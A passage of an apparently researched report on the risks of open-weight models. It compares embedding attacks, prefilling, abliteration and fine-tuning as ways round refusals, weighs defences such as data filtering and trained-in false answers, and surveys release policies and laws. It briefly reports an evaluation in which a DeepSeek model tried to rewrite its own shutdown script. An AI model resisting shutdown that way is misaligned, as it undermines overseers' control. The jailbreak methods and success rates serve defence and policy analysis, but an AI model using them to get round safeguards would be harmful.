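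That is what one would expect if the knowledge is really missing. An attacker who already had a dangerous document could encode it in an embedding, as Kuratov and colleagues did with ordinary passages, but could just as easily paste it into the prompt.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract before a question, models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the attacker also fine-tuned the model. A person who can find the right document gains less from the model because they can read it themselves, though the model might still help them understand or apply it.

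Filtering also works against only some kinds of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better against weapons because building one requires precise facts from a few documents, while writing insults and threats doesn't. Filtering is therefore a poor substitute for refusals when a request needs only common knowledge.

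Even for biology, 10,000 fine-tuning steps are a modest barrier to someone who already has the hardware and code. O'Brien and colleagues expect the bottleneck to be good training material, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their evidence comes from fairly small models that are weaker than other open models of their size. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

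### Why missing information is no guarantee

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a developer cannot certify a filtered model based only on how little information it contains. Certifying the model would mean proving that nobody could restore a capability in fewer than, say, a thousand updates.

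Their measure is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, receives an input *x* of either 1 or −1 and outputs *abx*. The harmful skill is to output *x* itself. With *a* = 0 the output is always zero, which reveals nothing about the right answer. An attacker who fine-tunes the model lowers the loss

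$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = b(ab-1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a(ab-1)$$

If *b* = 1, the gradients are −1 and 0, so one step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and fully restores the skill. If *b* = 0, both gradients are zero, so this kind of training never changes *a* or *b*. The two models give identical outputs, and neither contains any information about the answer. A guarantee based only on how much of that information a model contains would have to cover both models, so it could not promise resistance for more than one step.

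Large models can be rescaled in the same way, because attention multiplies two sets of numbers together. Scaling one set up and the other down by the same factor leaves every output unchanged but alters how fast fine-tuning works. Rosati and colleagues rescaled O'Brien's models this way, then fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs and the median speed.

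| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions, and it made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one had been. Rosati and colleagues call the original result an artefact of how the developers happened to write down the weights. These results don't fully support that claim, because the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on new questions, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions can rise without the model learning much biology. The test also ran for far fewer steps than O'Brien's 10,000. Rosati and colleagues say that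 filtering and unlearning can still be useful, and that their result limits only what information alone can certify.

Rescaling the weights doesn't help someone attacking through embeddings. An embedding attack leaves the weights fixed, and a rescaled model responds to every input exactly as before, so the gradients that guide the search are the same. Rosati and colleagues' objection concerns retraining. Embedding inputs can't extract knowledge that a model lacks, however its weights are scaled.

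### Giving attackers false answers

Filtering comes too late for models that developers have already trained. In August, *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposed that developers instead accept that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and make the answers those attackers then get untrustworthy.

During training, the program simulates abliteration and trains the altered model to give fluent, confident answers that get a critical detail wrong, such as a quantity or the order of steps. It also trains the unaltered model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before.

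An experiment with a harmless phrase shows that a model can learn to behave very differently before and after abliteration. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to say the phrase only while under simulated attack. The model then said it in 0.55 per cent of responses normally and 99.98 per cent after a real abliteration. A model taught the phrase in the usual way said it in 78.31 per cent of responses normally and 0.14 per cent after abliteration.

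Russinovich tried the full method on eight models, and seven met targets set in advance. After abliteration, 51 to 90 per cent of those seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the described procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack. An AI judge identified the flaws. A human expert confirmed 85.7 per cent of them in a sample but also found many that the judge had missed in both defended and undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halved the estimated benefit.

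Attackers can recover some correct answers by repeating a request and combining the results. In small tests with 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests to Qwen3 14B and 15 of 24 to Qwen3.5 27B. Outside information helps attackers more. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3 14B on answers from another model whose refusals had been removed lowered the share of flawed answers from 83.4 to 29.5 per cent. The defence also fails completely if an undefended version of the same model is already public.

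Text jailbreaks don't trigger the false answers. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended Qwen3 14B with ordinary prompts, 18.6 per cent of its answers had fatal flaws, about the same as for the original model. An embedding attack also leaves the weights unchanged, so it would probably get correct answers too. Someone who knew about the defence might use embeddings for that reason.

The method also carries risks. A false procedure can be more dangerous than a true one, and an audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9 per cent of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3 per cent of the undefended models' answers. People who download altered models for innocent purposes could receive confident falsehoods without knowing why. One model, gpt-oss-20b, gave wrong answers about harmless laboratory procedures more often even without an attack. Anyone could use the same training to hide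 other misleading behaviour in a model they share. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and says that a release would need a clear warning to users and better checks that the false answers are safe.

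## Does releasing weights increase exposure? The argument premise by premise

The weaknesses described so far suggest an argument that the embedding input makes open-weight releases more dangerous:

1. Releasing a model's weights gives everyone permanent access to its embedding input.
2. The embedding input allows attacks that a text interface blocks.
3. No safeguard built into the weights reliably stops those attacks.
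4. People can't already get the same harmful answers by other means.
5. Therefore, releasing weights increases harm through the embedding input.

The claims about access, attacks and safeguards are largely true, but the claim that people have no other means is mostly false. Anyone who can supply embeddings to a downloaded model can also fine-tune it, remove its refusals or write the start of its answer. Releasing weights can still increase harm, but the embedding input probably accounts for very little of the increase.

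### Permanent access

The developer of a closed model can withdraw a version after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

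The permanence of a release favours attackers, because attacks keep improving while the safeguards in a released copy stay the same. Schwinn and Geisler published a stronger attack on the circuit-breaker models only a month after the defence came out. A company running those models as a service could have replaced them, but nobody could update the copies that other people had downloaded.

One objection is that many people who can download a model can't run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far beyond the memory of a home computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that only well-resourced attackers are likely to modify the largest models themselves. (Their co-authors include staff of Z.AI, which publishes the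 open-weight GLM models.)

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism replies in CTC Sentinel (2026) that size is "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Someone with enough hardware could run a model without refusals and sell access to others. That is a good reason not to rely on size, but it has little to do with embedding inputs. A seller would probably remove the model's refusals once and let customers type their requests.

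Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to find problems and cancel the release, but it doesn't limit what people can do with the weights once they have them.

### Attacks that text can't make

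A text interface does block embedding attacks, but it may not block the harmful answer, which is what the attacker wants.

Hadley's organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 open and closed models to requests for help with terrorism. The testers asked each question once, without a jailbreak. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

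Government testers have had similar results with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied when asked again a few times. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 on developing software exploits and attacking a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either task. An attacker with those aims would not need to use embeddings.

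These results show that many current models are poorly defended, and the results could change. If developers widely adopt defences like AdLIRA, which blocked text attacks much better than embedding attacks, the difference between the two kinds of access will grow.

### Safeguards that stop most attackers

It may be unfair to expect a built-in safeguard to stop embedding attacks reliably. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome. By that standard, some of the defences described earlier help, because they make an attacker search for longer or cause answers to deteriorate after a compliant opening.

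The trouble with this standard is that attackers can share their work, including reusable sets of embeddings like those Schwinn and colleagues found. Few of the people who download that work would have to search for an attack themselves, so a safeguard has to be burdensome for the most capable attacker willing to publish the result.

The claim that no safeguard is reliable holds for trained refusals and for knowledge that remains hidden in the weights. Facts the model never learned are a more serious exception.

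### Other ways to get the same answers

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond a stated baseline such as existing technology or closed models. The same reasoning applies to individual attack methods, so the marginal exposure from the embedding input is the harm it makes possible beyond what an attacker could already do by other means.

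A person with the weights can reduce a model's refusals in several ways. In TamperBench, fine-tuning made every model tested highly compliant. Hadley cites earlier research in which less than $200 of fine-tuning cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1 per cent. Abliteration, another method, needs no training.

Many people wouldn't have to alter a model themselves. In July 2026, the platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no refusals or filters, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Hadley tested 27 models, including two such public models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Compliance doesn't guarantee a useful answer, and Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse.

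Prefilling is simpler still, because it requires no search and no change to the weights. In the largest study of prefilling, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (FAR.AI, February 2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine tested 50 models from six providers with 23 prefilling strategies. Their main test used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

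Every model gave harmful answers, and attack success rates often exceeded 95 per cent. Among six large recent models, nearly all had rates close to 100 per cent. The most resistant, a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, had a rate of 75 per cent. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

Those rates are for a very persistent attacker. Each strategy had five variants, making 115 attempts per request, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked, but two AI judges both had to rate the answer as strongly helpful. The researchers also sent each plain request 115 times without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83 per cent of requests that way, so prefilling added little for that model. It added far more for Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next, which refused most plain requests.

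The study also tested versions of three models with their refusals removed by abliteration. With five attempts and no prefilling, the abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 78.2 per cent of requests (Qwen3-Next reasoning model), 91.6 per cent (ordinary Qwen3-Next) and 98.3 per cent (gpt-oss-120b). Prefilling the original models had produced harmful answers about as often. Another AI model compared the two sets of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better in 86.9 per cent of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated models' answers better in 85.8 and 92.2 per cent of cases for the two Qwen models.

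Prefilling can make a model less capable. Most strategies lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, though they hardly affected Qwen3-Next. The harmful requests needed little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The study therefore shows that prefilling easily bypasses refusals, but not that it would help someone solve a difficult technical problem.

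### Could embeddings still offer something extra?

As the previous section explained, someone with only a few questions might save computing time by using an embedding attack instead of fine-tuning. The best argument that the embedding input matters is that it may be the most convenient method, even if it is redundant. But a ready-made copy without refusals requires no attack, and prefilling requires no gradients.

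Embedding attacks might also succeed on requests where everything else fails. Suppose the other methods together work on a share *a* of requests, and embedding attacks work on a share *e*. The share *m* that only embedding attacks can unlock must then satisfy

$$\max(0,\ e-a) \;\le\; m \;\le\; \min(e,\ 1-a)$$

Embeddings can add successes only on requests where the other methods failed, which sets the upper limit. For the Qwen3-Next reasoning model, abliteration alone worked on 78.2 per cent of requests, so embeddings could add at most 21.8 per cent. For gpt-oss-120b, they could add at most 1.7 per cent. Counting prefilling and fine-tuning as well can only lower these limits.

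The studies described so far report how often each attack works, but we can't tell from those rates exactly how much the successful requests overlap. Embedding attacks may succeed on a few requests where fine-tuning fails. But there can't be many such requests where the alternatives already work almost every time.

### An invented example

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests (all figures here are invented for illustration). Text attacks get answers to 60 of them. Fine-tuning gets answers to those 60 and to 35 more. Embedding attacks get answers to the same 60, to 29 of the additional 35, and to one request that no other attack can get answered.

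| Methods available | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Text attacks | 60 |
| Text and embedding attacks | 90 |
| Text attacks and fine-tuning | 95 |
| All three | 96 |

If the developer had kept the model closed and offered only a text interface, attackers would have obtained 60 answers. Releasing the weights adds 36 more, one of which is due to the embedding input.

A study that compared embedding attacks only with text attacks would find that embedding attacks add 30 answers. That figure is correct for someone who can't fine-tune the model, but much too high for someone who can.

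The small marginal figure can also lead readers to underestimate the risk of releasing weights. Blocking only embedding attacks would prevent one answer and blocking only fine-tuning would prevent six, but blocking both would prevent 36. Each method looks fairly unimportant while the other is available, so dismissing them one at a time does not show that releasing the weights is harmless. It would also be a mistake for a developer to spend heavily on stopping embedding attacks while leaving fine-tuning easy.

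Counting requests also treats them all as equally serious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the one extra request concerned a weapon that could kill thousands, it could matter more than the other 35. But there is no evidence that embedding attacks do especially well on the most dangerous requests.

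### Three comparisons

People who disagree about open weights are often comparing a release with different alternatives.

In the example, releasing the weights adds 36 answers if text attacks work equally well on the closed version. But a closed service can also run filters and suspend accounts. If these cut successful text attacks from 60 to 40, the release adds 56 answers, and embeddings still account for only one of them. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, and the release would add fewer answers if the service's protections were weak.

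**Open models that people already have.** If existing open models would answer 94 of the 96 requests just as well, the new release adds only two. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a comparison of this general kind that OpenAI made before releasing gpt-oss.

Kimi K3 shows that a new open model can substantially increase what attackers can do, even without embedding attacks. It scored 32 per cent on a test of developing exploits, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyberattacks in June. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying, so the increase came entirely from its greater ability.

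Comparing each release only with earlier ones can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten successive models each add two answers, every release looks minor, but the total rises by 20. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects such comparisons for open-weight releases as a "slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

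Competition can make the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes policies that let a company reduce its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A baseline can also go out of date quickly. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. By July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

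**An open model without an embedding input.** Only one answer differs in this comparison. It is hypothetical, since every usable release includes the embedding input, but it is the only one of the three comparisons that isolates that input's effect. It helps in deciding how much effort to put into defences against embedding attacks, while the other two are more useful for deciding whether to release a model.

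### Cases where the embedding input matters by itself

The embedding input matters more when an attacker can use it but not the alternatives, most clearly on a hosted service that accepts embeddings. The service's customers can't alter the weights, so in the invented example embedding attacks would give them 30 more answers than text attacks, instead of one. The gain would be smaller if the service also allowed prefilling, or if customers could run the same model on their own hardware.

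A locked phone could be similar. Suppose its maker installs an open-weight model and prevents users from changing it, but lets apps send it embeddings. An attacker could develop an attack using a public copy of the model, then run it on the phone. Someone who only wanted forbidden information could get it from the public copy, but attacking the phone would matter if the installed model could do things the copy couldn't, such as read the owner's messages or operate other apps.

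Attackers might also share soft prompts. Twenty embeddings for Gemma 2 9B take up about 143 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, compared with about 18 gigabytes for a full altered copy of the model. People who already have the model could download the file and use it without any training. A hosting platform that looks for altered models might not notice a soft prompt.

But other attacks are small too. The opening words used in prefilling take up only a few bytes, and the direction that abliteration removes is a single list of numbers, about 7 kilobytes for the same model. A soft prompt would have a clear advantage only if it worked better than these attacks or did less damage to the model's answers.

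Embedding inputs could also become more important if developers make models that resist fine-tuning, abliteration, prefilling and text attacks, but not embedding attacks. Nothing described so far comes close to resisting all four.

### What auditors and defenders gain

The access that makes embedding attacks possible also lets outsiders find weaknesses before criminals exploit them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that people who can inspect a model's weights and gradients can run stronger tests than those who can only send it text. Schwinn and Geisler, for example, could re-test circuit breakers because they had the defended models.

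Che and colleagues found that embedding attacks can also help predict how well a model will resist text attacks. A developer could therefore use them to find a weak model before anyone discovers a text jailbreak for it. Several of the adversarial training methods described earlier depend on embedding attacks.

Soft prompts can also measure how accessible a capability is in a model. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses them this way and finds large differences between tasks. The results come from small models, and researchers often have to correct or interpret them. A failed search doesn't prove that a capability is absent, since the model may have it but be sensitive to how the task is presented.

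Open weights help with more than embedding research. UK AISI says some of its safety research requires them. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after the company retires it, whereas an open one remains available. That permanence also means a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model. Some work requires more than the weights. Tracing a bias to its source, for example, also requires the training data.

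A developer could give auditors the same technical access privately. Tse and colleagues think giving vetted researchers access would preserve many of the benefits of openness without the full risk of a public release. But the developer would choose who gets access, and could exclude its critics or researchers it had never heard of. Public weights let anyone check the developer's claims and publish the result.

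The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be judged by what it adds to the open models already available. Researchers can already study embedding attacks on many of these models, and much of the work described here used Llama 3 8B, from 2024, so one more release adds little to general research on these attacks. It adds more if the new model has abilities that earlier open models lack or an untested defence, since researchers can't learn how well that defence works by attacking a different model.

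## What laws and release policies require of open-weight developers

Laws on open-weight models rarely address embedding inputs specifically. The European Union comes closest. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attackers, and the EU's code of practice mentions both fine-tuning and jailbreaking. US federal policy requires less of open-weight developers, and China's rules for AI services focus on content. Much of the testing before a release is therefore up to the developer.

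### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

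Open-source developers don't have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All open-source developers must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and must not charge for it.

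These exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they release the weights openly.

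A common estimate of the computation used in training is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters would cross the systemic-risk threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, but one with 8 billion would need about 208 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which appears in many of the embedding experiments, on about 15 trillion. Models of that size fall outside the testing duty unless the Commission designates them individually.

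The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the FAQ, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. As of December 2026, the duty to test therefore applies in full to any newer systemic-risk model on the EU market, open or closed.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply almost entirely to the original developer, and rarely to people who alter a downloaded model. The Commission's guidelines treat those people as providers, the Act's word for responsible developers, only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. By the estimate above, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original took 10²⁵, the threshold is about 26,000 times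 higher than that. Abliteration and embedding attacks don't train the model.

### What the EU's code asks developers to test

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* or by justifying another method. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Developers must take the release strategy into account and test whether the safeguards work under such pressure.

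These passages don't name embedding inputs, but an embedding attack is a form of jailbreaking, and the two examples in brackets are not a complete list. The reference to release strategy also matters. A company that offers only a text chatbot can reasonably leave embedding attacks out of its tests because its users can't make them, but that reason doesn't apply to a company that plans to publish the weights.

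Other parts of the code support this reading. Developers must test with the same level of skill as the people who might misuse the model in the scenarios they consider. Anyone who downloads the weights can compute gradients, so testers who can only enter text would fall short of that standard. The code also says test teams should have access to the model's activations and gradients where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

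The code doesn't specify how many attacks a developer must try or what success rate is acceptable. That leaves room for weak testing, but developers must use methods that are at least state of the art, which could rule out outdated ones. For example, after Schwinn and Geisler published their better search against circuit breakers, a developer who kept using the old one would have had trouble calling it state of the art.

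A new attack of that kind can also oblige a developer to update its model report to the EU's AI Office. The developer of a closed model could then add safeguards or withdraw the model. The code lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but neither can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The safety margin may be the most demanding requirement for open models. A developer who judges a risk acceptable must allow for the possibility that someone circumvents or deactivates the safeguards, which is nearly certain with open weights. A careful developer would therefore have to show that the risk is acceptable even if the model never refuses. An embedding attack that only removes refusals would then make little difference to the decision to release.

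The code normally requires developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This follows the logic of marginal exposure, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

### US federal policy

US federal policy has moved away from requirements. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The order also led to a 2024 report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The report advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict those then available.

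The current administration's review process for new frontier models is voluntary. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models from US companies are exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it includes tests of tampering or embedding attacks, but any such tests would not apply to the exempt models.

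*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July. The main concerns were competition and security risks from Chinese models. Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Anthropic did not sign at first, but it also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

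A US law requiring approval before release would face legal and practical problems. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

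Other proposals would encourage US releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) recommends a safe harbour that would give their developers legal protection. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open models a national priority, because most of the capable open models are now Chinese. A safe harbour could improve safety if developers had to test their models under tampering to qualify. Otherwise, it would mainly make release less risky for the developer.

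### China and DeepSeek's release policy

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the measures mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with problems specific to advanced AI.

DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December 2026, addresses open weights much more directly. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now approves hosted services and weight releases separately. It compares each model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek calls a level of risk it treats as critical a "red line".

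| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without server filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red line, and the committee's approval |

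The tests without server filters matter because filters can change how a model behaves in an evaluation. In an outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them. The higher figure is more relevant to people who download the weights.

Removing the filters still leaves the model's trained refusals in place. If DeepSeek does nothing more, a model could pass because it refuses during testing, even though a user could easily get past those refusals after release. DeepSeek would need tampering tests or embedding attacks to detect this.

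程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that continue to work after release and considers releasing the model in stages. DeepSeek also records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could catch a series of small increases. But DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and the company hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders may be unable to check why a model passed.

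### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that an attacker would retrain the model, so they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity by retraining it themselves, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model web access, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag hacking competitions. Both versions therefore learned both to comply and to perform better in their subject.

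The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of capability in both areas. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially extend what open models could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The test is a much better guide to an open release than a test of the unmodified model, because it doesn't rely on refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results show only what its researchers could achieve in 2025. An attacker can return to the same weights later with better training methods or material. The comparison with other models also dates from August 2025, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since then.

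### When a fine-tuning test also covers embedding attacks

If a developer has already retrained a model to be as dangerous as possible, testing embedding attacks may add nothing. There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose an attacker adds *k* rows, *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, after a request. Someone who can change the weights could choose *k* rarely used tokens and overwrite their rows in the embedding table with those numbers:

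$$W'_{t_1} = A_1,\quad \ldots,\quad W'_{t_k} = A_k$$

If the person then types the request followed by those tokens, the layers receive exactly the same grid as in the embedding attack and give the same answer. (Some models also use the table to score the next token, so the person would have to leave that second use unchanged.) If *s* measures how much harmful help the model gives, it follows that

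$$\max_{\theta',\,x} \; s(\theta', x) \;\ge\; \max_{A} \; s(\theta, [E; A])$$

where θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for any altered weights and *x* for any text. The best possible change to the weights is at least as harmful as the best possible embedding attack.

A real test doesn't find the best possible change, so the guarantee may not hold in practice. In an invented example, a model could complete 50 of 100 hazardous tasks if it always cooperated, and an embedding attack gets it to complete 45. Thorough fine-tuning might teach the model enough to complete 58, and a developer who accepted the risk at that level would have covered the embedding attack too. But a crude fine-tuning run might remove the refusals and also damage the model, so that it completes only 40. The developer would then underestimate what an attacker could do with embeddings.

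OpenAI's test looks more like the thorough version, since OpenAI trained the model on the relevant skills. But the test covered only biology and cybersecurity, so it gives little information about embedding attacks that seek help with other crimes, such as fraud.

Fine-tuning tests are also less informative if the developer has added a defence against fine-tuning. The defence could make the retrained model look weak while leaving the original open to embedding attacks. Russinovich's false-answer method has a similar gap, since an embedding attack probably wouldn't trigger the false answers. A developer who relies on such a safeguard should test embedding attacks separately.

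A hosted service that accepts embeddings needs its own test as well, since a fine-tuning test may greatly exaggerate what its customers can do.

### Few developers have reported such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the published documentation for ten widely downloaded language model families, each from a different organisation and released between January and October 2025. The families included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and GLM-4.5.

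| Safeguard | Model families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model under tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and altered versions | 0 of 10 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests. The six mentions of training data are less impressive than they look, because some describe later safety training rather than the filtering of pretraining data.

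The survey covers only what companies reported, and a company may have run tests without publishing them. Casper and colleagues also didn't judge the quality of what companies reported. The figures are more than a year old. Z.AI mentioned none of the five safeguards in its GLM-4.5 documents but later released GLM-5.3 in stages, and DeepSeek's new policy requires its model cards to summarise the risk evaluation and explain the decision to publish.

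There is no agreed standard test for tampering. Fine-tuning attacks vary in their data, learning rate and length, and a safeguard may withstand one but fail against another. People can also weaken safeguards by pruning a model (deleting some weights), merging it with another model, or storing its weights at lower precision. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested tamper-resistant methods against fine-tuning and have not studied these other changes in the same adversarial way. Without a common standard, a developer can choose a test that its safeguards are likely to pass.

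### Choosing how to release a model

A developer with a finished model can publish the weights immediately, widen access in stages, withhold the weights above some level of capability, or let only selected researchers use the model. A developer still planning its training can also filter the training data. Every option that ends in publishing the weights lets people feed embeddings directly to the model, so this exposure is rarely a good reason to choose one option over another.

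Releasing weights immediately brings the benefits soonest. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect a model, and allow organisations to keep sensitive data on their own computers. Security teams can also run the model locally. There is little direct evidence of how large the economic benefits are. Özcan and colleagues cite a forecast that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of global GDP in the long run, but this is only indirect evidence about AI models. The main objection to immediate release is that a developer can't take the weights back after discovering a serious problem. This objection matters little for a model that is clearly weaker than existing open ones.

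**Staged release** gives the developer time to learn from early users. The EU code lists it as a possible safeguard, including an initial period in which the developer doesn't publish the weights. Competitors may release similar models during the delay. Early testing can also miss the attacks that matter most, because users of a hosted preview can look for text jailbreaks but can't try fine-tuning or embedding attacks unless the developer gives them deeper access.

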